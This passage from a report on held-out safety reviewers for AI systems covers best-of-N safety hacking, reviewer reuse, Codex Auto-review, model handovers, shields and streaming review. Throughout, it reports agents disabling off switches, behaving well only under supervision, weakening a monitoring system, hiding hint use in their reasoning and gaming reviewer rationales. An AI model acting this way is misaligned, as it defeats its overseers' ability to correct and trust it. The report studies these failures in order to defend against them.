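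In a comment on the earlier note, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that the hack was easy to carry out and probably needed little or no reasoning, and that a model can learn habits specific to a single task. The later experiments partly address the second point but not the first. The researchers say their results are consistent with earlier findings that the chain of thought stays informative when the model needs it to complete a task. A model that reads an answer from a file can easily leave that out of its reasoning. A model planning complicated sabotage might have to write the plan down, so reading the chain of thought may be more reliable for the hardest kinds of misbehaviour than for these simple ones. Still, developers can't assume that withholding the chain of thought from graders keeps it informative. They have to measure this, as OpenAI says it does.

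### Repeated attempts and picking the best output

Optimisation can also reach a held-out reviewer when nobody is training the model. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of unsafe outputs. If a model makes ten unsafe attempts and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With a hundred attempts, the chance is over 99%. If the reviewer missed only 1%, the chance would still be about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

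These figures assume that every attempt is unsafe. If only one draft in ten is, the chance that at least one unsafe draft passes in ten tries is about 5%. The reviewer's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. Ten nearly identical attempts will mostly get the same verdict, so they add little risk beyond the first, while ten varied attempts are more likely to include something the reviewer misses. The reviewer would also very probably block at least one of ten unsafe attempts, since the chance that all ten pass is about one in ten trillion if errors are independent. A developer who investigates after the first block is much safer than one who lets the model try again.

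The risk is greater when the system also selects the output with the highest reward. In the first section's example, holding the reviewer out of training kept the reward from favouring answer D, which the reviewer wrongly passed, over the equally unsafe answer A. But if a deployed system generates all four answers, discards those the reviewer rejects and releases the remaining answer with the highest reward, it will discard A and release D.

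Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call this safety hacking, meaning that a system selects an output that passes the reviewer but is actually unsafe. They separate the problem into contamination, the unsafe outputs that the reviewer lets through, and amplification, the extra preference that the reward gives those outputs. Let q be the probability that a single draft is unsafe, passes the reviewer and scores higher than any safe draft that passes could. The chance that the system releases an unsafe output from N drafts is then at least

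1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 0.01, the chance of failure is 63% for 100 drafts and 99% for 500. A more accurate reviewer lowers q, but if q is above zero, enough drafts make failure nearly certain. Wachi and colleagues also prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both the reviewer and the reward are arbitrarily small, so a good average benchmark score can't rule it out.

In their toy example, 39% of drafts are safe and pass the reviewer, 1% are unsafe but still pass, and the reviewer rejects the other 60%. The reward is much noisier for the unsafe drafts, so it sometimes overrates them badly. With one draft, 2.3% of released outputs are unsafe. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96% are unsafe, and the true quality of the released outputs falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. If the system picks at random from the drafts that pass, instead of by reward, the unsafe share stays near its starting level,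 so the ranking causes the failure, not the number of drafts.

The effect was much milder with real language models. Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. They compared two reward models for choosing among the answers that passed, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to determine which of those answers were actually unsafe.

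| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 draft | Unsafe, 256 drafts | Of which no safe draft had passed | Of which an unsafe draft beat a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Both rows used the same drafts and reviewer. More drafts made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. A held-out reviewer's reliability therefore depends partly on the reward that chooses among the drafts it passes, even if that reward has nothing to do with safety. The rates are approximate because the classifier used to judge safety also makes mistakes.

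A developer can limit amplification by forbidding the system to concentrate too heavily on a few drafts. Wachi and colleagues show that the unsafe share can then differ from the share among passed drafts, κ, by at most

√((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

C measures how much more likely selection is to pick an output than a random choice among those that pass. At C = 1 the choice is random and amplifies nothing. If κ is 2.5% and C is 2, the unsafe share could still be as high as 18%, so the guarantee is loose, but it holds however many drafts the system generates. The guarantee isn't always worth having, since with Skywork the method based on this idea released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simply taking the top score.

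All of this assumes that the system generates each draft independently. An agent that sees why a draft failed and revises it could find the reviewer's mistakes faster, and Wachi and colleagues don't estimate how much faster.

### A robot with an imperfect safety check

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) found the same problem with a simulated robot arm. A model used camera images and instructions to propose up to 75 short movements at each decision. A verifier simulated the outcome of each movement and scored it for safety and for progress on the task, and the robot carried out the one with the highest combined score. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as noise in object positions with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and compared it with an accurate version. Nobody trained the model against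 either version.

Over 60 task settings and three kinds of error, the results were:

| | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, imperfect verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More candidates still helped on average with the imperfect verifier, but it reduced safety violations only about a fifth as much as the perfect one did. Results got worse for some groups of tasks. In tasks near simulated human hands, with a verifier that exaggerated the arm's movements, the violation rate rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75. The researchers chose that group because it showed the effect clearly, so it isn't typical.

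Khattar and colleagues also checked how the unsafe movements got through. Sometimes the verifier predicted a violation, but the expected progress outweighed it. Developers can fix that by rejecting every movement with a predicted violation, as a reviewer with the power to block would. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions from runs with noisy positions, and the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The verifier had predicted no violation for any of these choices, so a stricter rule based on the same predictions couldn't have caught them.

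Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, reduced the problem somewhat. When the verifier underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, the violation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.2%, and the arm completed more tasks safely. No single degree of randomness was best for every kind of error. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress nearly eliminated violations in the tasks near human hands, but worsened results across the tasks where the verifier underestimated the arm's response.

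### Choosing model versions by the reviewer's verdicts

Developers make many training choices by hand, including which data and penalties to use and when to stop. If they consult the held-out reviewer each time, its verdicts gradually shape the model.

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 prompts and picks the one the reviewer flags least. Suppose also that the reviewer would flag 5% of each version's answers in the long run. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If they vary independently, the chosen version will have a measured rate of about 3.3%, although it is no safer than the others and only happens to suit these prompts.

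Choosing each new version based on the last result can make this worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 examples a random label and 10,000 random measurements, and used half of the examples for training and half as a held-out test set. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed related to the label in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out half, although its true accuracy could only be 50% because the labels were random.

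The analyst never trained on the held-out half in the ordinary sense and used it only to confirm each measurement, making 10,000 checks in all. Each check revealed very little, but the measurements that passed were, by luck, slightly correlated with the labels in that half, by about 0.015 on average. Adding up 500 of these shifts the classifier's total by about a third of its standard deviation, which is enough to produce 63% accuracy.

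In *The reusable holdout*, a plain-language account by one of the researchers, Hardt (2015) says that scores on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions often keep rising after true performance has stopped improving. He expects the same to happen with the internal benchmarks that companies use repeatedly to choose between models. A safety reviewer can easily become one of those benchmarks.

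As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the developers and the held-out data. The developers submit a measurement, and the program compares its value on the training data with its value on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, the program stopped the analyst from fitting the held-out half. In another experiment, where 20 of the measurements were related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

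The method works because each answer depends very little on any single held-out example. The number of times developers can learn that a result was wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples. By comparison, *The Generic Holdout* reports that the number of questions a dataset can support grows only in proportion to its size with ordinary reuse, but exponentially if researchers fix all their questions in advance.

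In a simpler version that suits a safety reviewer well, the developers learn only whether a model passed, and they get no more results after a set number of failures. With 20 checks and at most two failures, they could see only 211 sequences of results, compared with more than a million if any number could fail. The chance that the next check misleads them is at most 211 times the chance for a check planned in advance. If a planned check would mislead them one time in 10,000, the next check would do so at most about 2% of the time. Developers who want to test a held-out reviewer during a training run could use the same approach by fixing in advance the number of checks and the result that would stop the run.

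This protects the test examples but doesn't make the reviewer's judgment reliable. A reviewer that always passes a certain kind of harmful answer will also pass it on fresh prompts, so the developers still need people or a different reviewer to check its verdicts.

How quickly developers exploit the reviewer depends on what they do when a model fails. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and gives the money to the first who can. That person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so anybody can look up the translation before claiming the money. A developer who discards each failed model and starts again with an unrelated idea is like Alice, while one who trains against the test is like Bob.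 Real developers are somewhere in between, though the essay argues that in ordinary machine learning, choosing models by their test results causes far less overfitting than training does.

Acting like Alice is expensive. In the essay's example from the first section, only 18% of models pass the test, so a developer would train between five and six models on average to get one that does. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* lists the cost of retraining among the things that depend on which signals developers leave out of training. Few companies could afford to discard five full training runs of a frontier model, and the rest would be tempted to adjust the failed model until it passed.

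The method also needs some of the ideas to be good. If only 1% of models are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. A commenter adds that real training ideas probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less than the example suggests. Several detectors with unrelated errors would help more, according to the essay, but Aether's results suggest that developers should measure whether the errors stay unrelated during training.

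Finally, the reviewer has to be software that the model can't tamper with. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

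## How a reviewer overrides an output and explains the decision

A reviewer outside the training reward protects people only if the system acts on its verdicts. The simplest action is to block the output, but a developer can also replace the output, have the model try again, pass the request to a different model or call in a person.

| Override | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | No acceptable version exists | The user gets nothing, even when the reviewer is wrong |
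| Send a fixed reply | A standard answer helps, such as contact details for a crisis line | The reply ignores the details of the request |
| Ask for a rewrite | The request is legitimate and only part of the answer is unsafe | Each new attempt is another chance to get past the reviewer |
| Hand the request to another model | The first model's ability is what makes the request dangerous | Legitimate users get weaker help |
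| Stop the text as it streams | Users expect to see text at once | They have already read the beginning |
| Refuse an action | An agent is about to do something hard to undo | The task may stop halfway |
| Alert a person | The case is serious or unclear | People are slow, and they get tired |

A fixed reply needs no further review because people wrote it in advance. A rewrite or another model's answer is new text, so the reviewer has to check it too.

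### Handing a request to a weaker model

Anthropic uses handovers for its most capable public models. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with Fable for general use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that classifiers check for protected biology tasks and harmful outputs. When one is triggered, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to somebody planning a weapon.

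Which model takes over a request depends on the original model and the risk, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5.5 sends risky cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or developing frontier language models to Opus 5. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request outright. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

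The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so they can edit the message. Developers who build on the models get automatic switching only if they set it up. Anthropic sends them a technically successful response marked as a refusal, so a program that checks only for errors wouldn't detect the block.

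A false alarm does less damage when the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. That made it easier for Anthropic to start cautiously, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.

### Auto-review, from request to verdict

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network or change files elsewhere. Until April 2026, it had to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, unless the user had given it full access.

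Asking the user often worked badly, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Frustrated users switched to full access or approved requests they didn't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Auto-review gives the decision to a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the technical documentation, sets out the process:

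1. Codex works inside the sandbox, and nobody reviews what it does there.
2. When it needs to cross the boundary, it submits the exact action for approval.
3. The reviewer receives the request and a shortened transcript, with the user's messages, Codex's visible updates and the relevant commands and results. It doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context but can't change anything.
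4. The reviewer considers the security policy, what the user wanted and the likely effects of the action. It returns a verdict and a rationale.
5. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it denies the request, Codex receives the rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.
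6. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, the system ends the turn.

Users can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, which roughly fits OpenAI's statement that Codex now stops for approval about 200 times less often. The proportions vary with the task and the settings.

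The snapshot counts verdicts, not mistakes. OpenAI measured accuracy separately:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Reviewer approved 99.1% |
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible changes | Reviewer denied 90.3% |
| Prompt injections, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Reviewer denied 99.3% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench, a monitoring benchmark | Reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1% of cases |

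The 99.1% figure measures agreement with users, some of whom approve requests without understanding them. It is therefore stronger evidence that Auto-review rarely gets in users' way than that its approvals are correct. The prompt-injection result covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although its researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. The MonitoringBench figure also reflects a lenient standard, because a single denial anywhere in a sequence of actions counts as a catch.

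OpenAI separated the roles because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval requests as obstacles. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting, so its independence comes from having a different job. It may share some blind spots with the agent it checks. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and judging what the user wanted.

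Testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a security guarantee or consider it a protection against scheming. A model that is hiding its aims could write an innocent-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions. OpenAI recommends other checks for scheming, including monitoring the chain of thought.

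### Judging against a written policy

Companies can edit the policy that Auto-review applies. OpenAI takes this approach further in gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies content under whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with a traditional classifier, which is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content as input, reasons about how the policy applies and returns a classification.

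OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says a good policy has four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short borderline examples. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens works best. It can apply several policies at once with a small loss of accuracy.

Suppose a video game forum has a rule, C1, that bans offers to sell cheating software, but it allows people to discuss such software. The forum gives the model this policy and a post offering a cheating tool for £5. The model might return the verdict "violation", the rule number C1 and a one-sentence rationale that the post offers cheating software for sale. If the forum later bans requests to buy such software too, it adds a line to the policy, and the model can apply the new rule in its next verdict.

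The forum could also ask for only a 0 or 1, which is faster, but OpenAI's guide claims that the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, and often catches details it would otherwise miss.

OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The tool reviews ChatGPT's answers and checks images and videos as they are being generated so that it can block unsafe ones. Running it takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs review.

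Traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so developers may have to choose between accuracy and quick changes. Anthropic, for example, spent several weeks changing its biology safeguard. It rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related handovers then fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

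### What explanations are for

A reviewer's rationale can help a model fix its work, because the model doesn't have to guess what was wrong. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

Users need explanations in order to appeal. A scientist who knows that a biology classifier stopped a request can rephrase it, report a mistake or ask their organisation to apply for Anthropic's verified access. Someone who sees only a vague refusal may not know that any of these would help.

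Auditors can use the rule numbers to count how many blocks each rule causes, then read a sample of the disputed cases. If most mistaken blocks fall under the same rule, its wording is probably too broad. In its guide, OpenAI suggests testing a new policy on sample content before adopting it. If the problem is instead that Auto-review receives too many harmless requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust what the sandbox allows, for example by adding a folder that Codex regularly needs.

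A rationale that names a real problem can be useful for repair even if it had nothing to do with the verdict, but an auditor needs to know what caused the verdict.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can give a sensible reason that played little part in its decision. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before the verdict and can also give a short rationale. In OpenAI's suggested format, the rationale comes after the verdict, so it can't have influenced the verdict, although it may accurately summarise the earlier reasoning. That reasoning could have influenced the verdict, but the model may also have responded to something it didn't mention.

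OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for reaching the experts' verdicts, and a model can earn that reward with a correct verdict even if its explanation is misleading. The accuracy tests that OpenAI published with gpt-oss-safeguard also score the verdicts, so a high score isn't evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

In the earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B kept using a hint while mentioning it less, which shows that written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. But the model wasn't acting as a judge, and a penalty encouraged the omission, so the result doesn't show how often a reviewer's reasoning does the same.

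Researchers could test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the content and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a reviewer attributes a block to one sentence, researchers can delete that sentence and resubmit the answer. If the reviewer still blocks it, either the sentence wasn't decisive or the answer had another fault that was enough on its own. Researchers can also change a detail the explanation doesn't mention, such as the user's name.

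Suppose changing the name reverses 30 of 200 verdicts, and asking again with no changes reverses 10 because the model's answers vary between attempts. The name then probably accounts for about 20 of the reversals, so in roughly a tenth of cases the explanation left out something that affected the verdict. Until developers have run tests like these on their own reviewer, auditors should treat its rationales as leads to check.

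### What an explanation gives away

A rationale also shows the model what the reviewer objects to. Codex's parameters don't change during a session, but the rationale becomes part of the text Codex works from. Codex can use it to find a safer action or a request that only looks safer. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, and the limit on denials also restricts how many rationales Codex can collect before the system stops it.

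Human attackers can learn from explanations as well. WinBuzzer (2026) points out that Anthropic's visible handover notices show adversarial users where a classifier intervenes. According to its report, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around and may cause more false alarms while it adjusts the classifiers. Anthropic also charges for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Because this means honest users pay for false alarms, Anthropic charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

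Developers can limit what they reveal by giving different people different amounts of detail. A user might learn only which category of rule applied, while auditors see the full reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard makes this easier because it outputs its reasoning separately from its verdict. But the less developers tell the model whose output was overridden, the less likely it is to fix that output.

The risk grows if developers later train on the sessions, because records in which Codex receives a denial, reads the rationale and then gets approval contain many examples of what the reviewer accepts. The reviewer would then no longer be held out of training.

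### Overrides during training

A reviewer can also override a model while it is still learning. Researchers studied this in simulated agents and robots before language models became common. One of their tools is the shield, a program that prevents an agent from taking unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). They treat the problem as a game against the environment, and the shield permits only actions after which the agent can stay safe even if the environment makes the worst possible move at every step.

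In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and it must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before the agent can close it. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 the level could reach 100. This way, it intervenes while an overflow can still be prevented.

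A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. With replacement, developers have to decide what the agent should learn about the action it wanted to take. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- They can punish the unsafe choice. The agent then learns to avoid it, though without any guarantee.
- They can give the unsafe choice the reward that the safe replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop choosing it.

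In either case, the shield has to stay on after training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that provides shielding software, still lists modelling the environment among the obstacles to using the method. A language model's environment includes anything a user might ask, so it is far harder to model than a water tank.

The second option adds no penalty, but the override still affects training. The three answers from the first section have rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. If the reviewer replaces A during training with a fixed refusal that earns 0, and the developer credits this 0 to A, the average reward falls from 0.67 to 0.37. The update now pushes the model away from A and toward B. Answer D, which is as unsafe as A but gets past the reviewer, would keep its reward of 0.9 and become the highest-rewarded answer.

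To keep the reviewer held out, the developer would have to score the answer the model gave before the override. This is easy with text but harder with actions, because nobody can observe the result of an action that the reviewer stopped.

### The robot that learned to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a simple example of how an override can change what an agent learns even without a penalty. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for working outside drops to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

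Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9, stepping outside earns nothing in itself, the task ends after one box, and the shutdown counts as an action forced on the robot. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, so it values stepping out at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa averages over what the robot did, so it values stepping out at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so a robot using Q-learning goes outside and a robot using Sarsa stays in.

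Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it can be interrupted and still learn to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does too after a simple change. The agent must still try every action often enough, so interruptions can't be certain from the start. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

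*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both Sarsa and policy gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. The update rule in the first section is a policy gradient method, so developers should expect a language model to adapt to overrides during training unless they take steps to prevent it.

### Agents that hide from the override

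*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to almost any kind of override. An agent's policy π gives the probability that the agent chooses each action. A separate function, P(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a actually happens in situation s. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it act.

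They tested four algorithms in a small world where an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, those rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The averages below follow from these rules.

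| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | What it does in simulation | What it tries in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

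An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the behaviour in the table.

Empirical Sarsa learns from the executed action, and it learned to avoid the supervised setting. Virtual Sarsa learns from the action its own policy would have chosen next, so it ignored the override, as Q-learning did. Evolution strategies, which search for the policy that earns the most total reward, produced an agent that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

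Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring overrides has a drawback. In two other small worlds, these algorithms left an off switch alone, as the researchers wanted, but took a drink that made the agent's later actions unreliable. The other two algorithms avoided the drink but disabled the off switch.

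These worlds have too few states and actions to show how often a language model would learn such habits, but they show that a developer can't tell from the absence of a penalty whether an agent will learn to avoid its overseer. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a filter on its actions. The filter was a trained model, as most reviewers of language models are.

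### Explaining a shield with decision trees

A shield's verdicts are calculated, so they can be explained exactly. But a shield is usually a table of situations and permitted actions too large for anyone to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions.

The first step is to calculate each action's risk, which is the probability that the agent will break the safety rule even if it takes the safest available action at every later step. A situation is safe if all actions have a risk below a chosen limit, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none do. It is unsafe if the agent has already broken the rule. In a dangerous situation, the shield permits only the least risky action.

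The user can then ask for up to three explanations. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the user wants to know why the car may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is under 5 metres.
3. The third traces what would happen otherwise. The car would move to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

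For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree covering the whole table had 555 nodes. In the new method, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second averaged about 45, so a user would have far less to consult. In the simpler motorway scenarios, where the car's speed was fixed, the single tree was already small and splitting it brought no real benefit.

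Unlike a language model's rationale, the first tree reproduces the shield's classification of every situation. An exact explanation can still confuse people, and Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees, leaving a user study for later. The explanation also depends on the shield's model of the world, so if that model leaves out a hazard, the tree will accurately explain a wrong decision.

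## What review costs in time and computing

A reviewer can block an unsafe output only if it finishes before the system releases that output. The user waits while the reviewer works, and the developer pays for the computing. The wait and the expense both depend on when the reviewer runs and how much it has to read.

### Where the delay comes from

When a system holds an answer until a reviewer passes it, most of the delay usually comes from waiting for the model to finish writing, not from the review itself. Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and a reviewer needs 36 milliseconds to judge a finished answer. Without a reviewer, the user starts reading almost at once. If the system holds a 160-token answer for review, the user waits 2 seconds for the writing and 0.036 seconds for the review, which is less than 2% of the total. For a 4,000-token answer, the wait would be about 50 seconds.

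If the reviewer rejects a draft and the model tries again, the user waits for a second draft and a second review. When the reviewer rejects a share b of drafts, the system writes 1/(1 − b) drafts on average for each answer it releases, so rejecting 1% of drafts adds only about 1% to the computing. But only users whose first draft was rejected wait longer, and they bear all of the extra delay.

Developers can shorten the wait by reviewing text in pieces, or avoid it by reviewing after release.

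| Arrangement | When the reviewer runs | What the user may see before an override |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, whole output | After the last word, before release | Nothing |
| Streaming, with a buffer | On each piece, before that piece appears | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Streaming, without a buffer | While the text appears | Everything up to the unsafe part, and some of what follows |
| Asynchronous | Alongside or after release | Possibly the whole output |

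Asynchronous review adds no delay, but users may have already read a response by the time the reviewer overrides it. It suits cases where harm builds up over a long conversation or where the developer can still undo it. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner this way so that users get fast replies and the company can still intervene. Actions that are hard to reverse need synchronous review, as when Codex waits for Auto-review before crossing the sandbox boundary.

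### Reviewing text as it streams

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that reads an answer one sentence at a time. The system holds each sentence in a buffer while the reviewer checks it and the model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after it has passed.

The researchers estimated the delay by replaying answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with 36 ms for each review. The last column below adds the wait for the first words, assuming the system generates 80 tokens a second and shows only text that has passed review.

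| Method | Delay added to the complete answer | Wait for the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Review the whole answer at the end | 36 ms | 2,036 ms |
| Pause the model after each piece to review it | 576 ms | 161 ms |
| Review each piece while the model writes the next | 36 ms | 161 ms |

Reviewing in parallel works at 80 tokens a second because the model takes 125 ms to write each ten-token piece, so each review finishes before the next piece is ready and only the last review adds to the total time. At 320 tokens a second, writing a piece takes about 31 ms, slightly less than reviewing one. The reviewer then falls about 5 ms further behind with each piece, and the total delay grows to 102.5 ms. These figures are simulated, and a busy service would add time for network traffic and queuing.

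Even with a buffer, a user may see part of an unsafe answer. Across five test sets, Yu and colleagues' reviewer flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. On their own test set, where answers include the model's reasoning, it flagged only 54.6% by the end of the first sentence. In the other cases, a user would have seen at least one sentence, although the opening of an unsafe answer is often harmless.

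Stopping early also saves computing, since the model doesn't write the rest of the answer. The average saving per unsafe answer ranged from 64 to 451 tokens across test sets. In ordinary use the saving is small. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe and stopping it saves 451 tokens, the average saving over all answers is less than half a token.

Frequent checks give a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. If 16 checks each had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer, 7.7% of safe answers would be flagged at least once. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 7.4% for their reviewer. Reviewers built for whole texts can do much worse on partial ones. When the researchers ran the whole-text version of Qwen3Guard on partial answers from their test set, it wrongly flagged 45.4% of the safe ones, compared with 12.6% for the streaming version. The test set resembles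 their own reviewer's training data, so it isn't a neutral comparison of their method with others, but both versions of Qwen3Guard were tested on the same answers.

Without a buffer, how much text the user sees before the override depends on the reviewer's speed relative to the model's. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

time for one review / time the model needs for one token

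In one set of measurements, Llama3-8B took 9.8 ms to generate each token and Llama3-70B took 99.2 ms. A 36 ms review would therefore take as long as generating 3.7 tokens with the smaller model, but only 0.4 of a token with the larger one. If the reviewer judged each of the smaller model's tokens separately, it would finish only about 27 reviews in the time the model took to write 100 tokens. A reviewer slower than the model has to judge longer pieces of text or skip some tokens.

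The streaming classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has to process the text separately, while *PGuard* (2026), like a probe, uses the internal state of the model writing it. PGuard scores the text so far as the model computes its next token. It also scores the user's request first, so the system can stop a dangerous request before the user sees any of the answer.

### How a cascade reduces the cost

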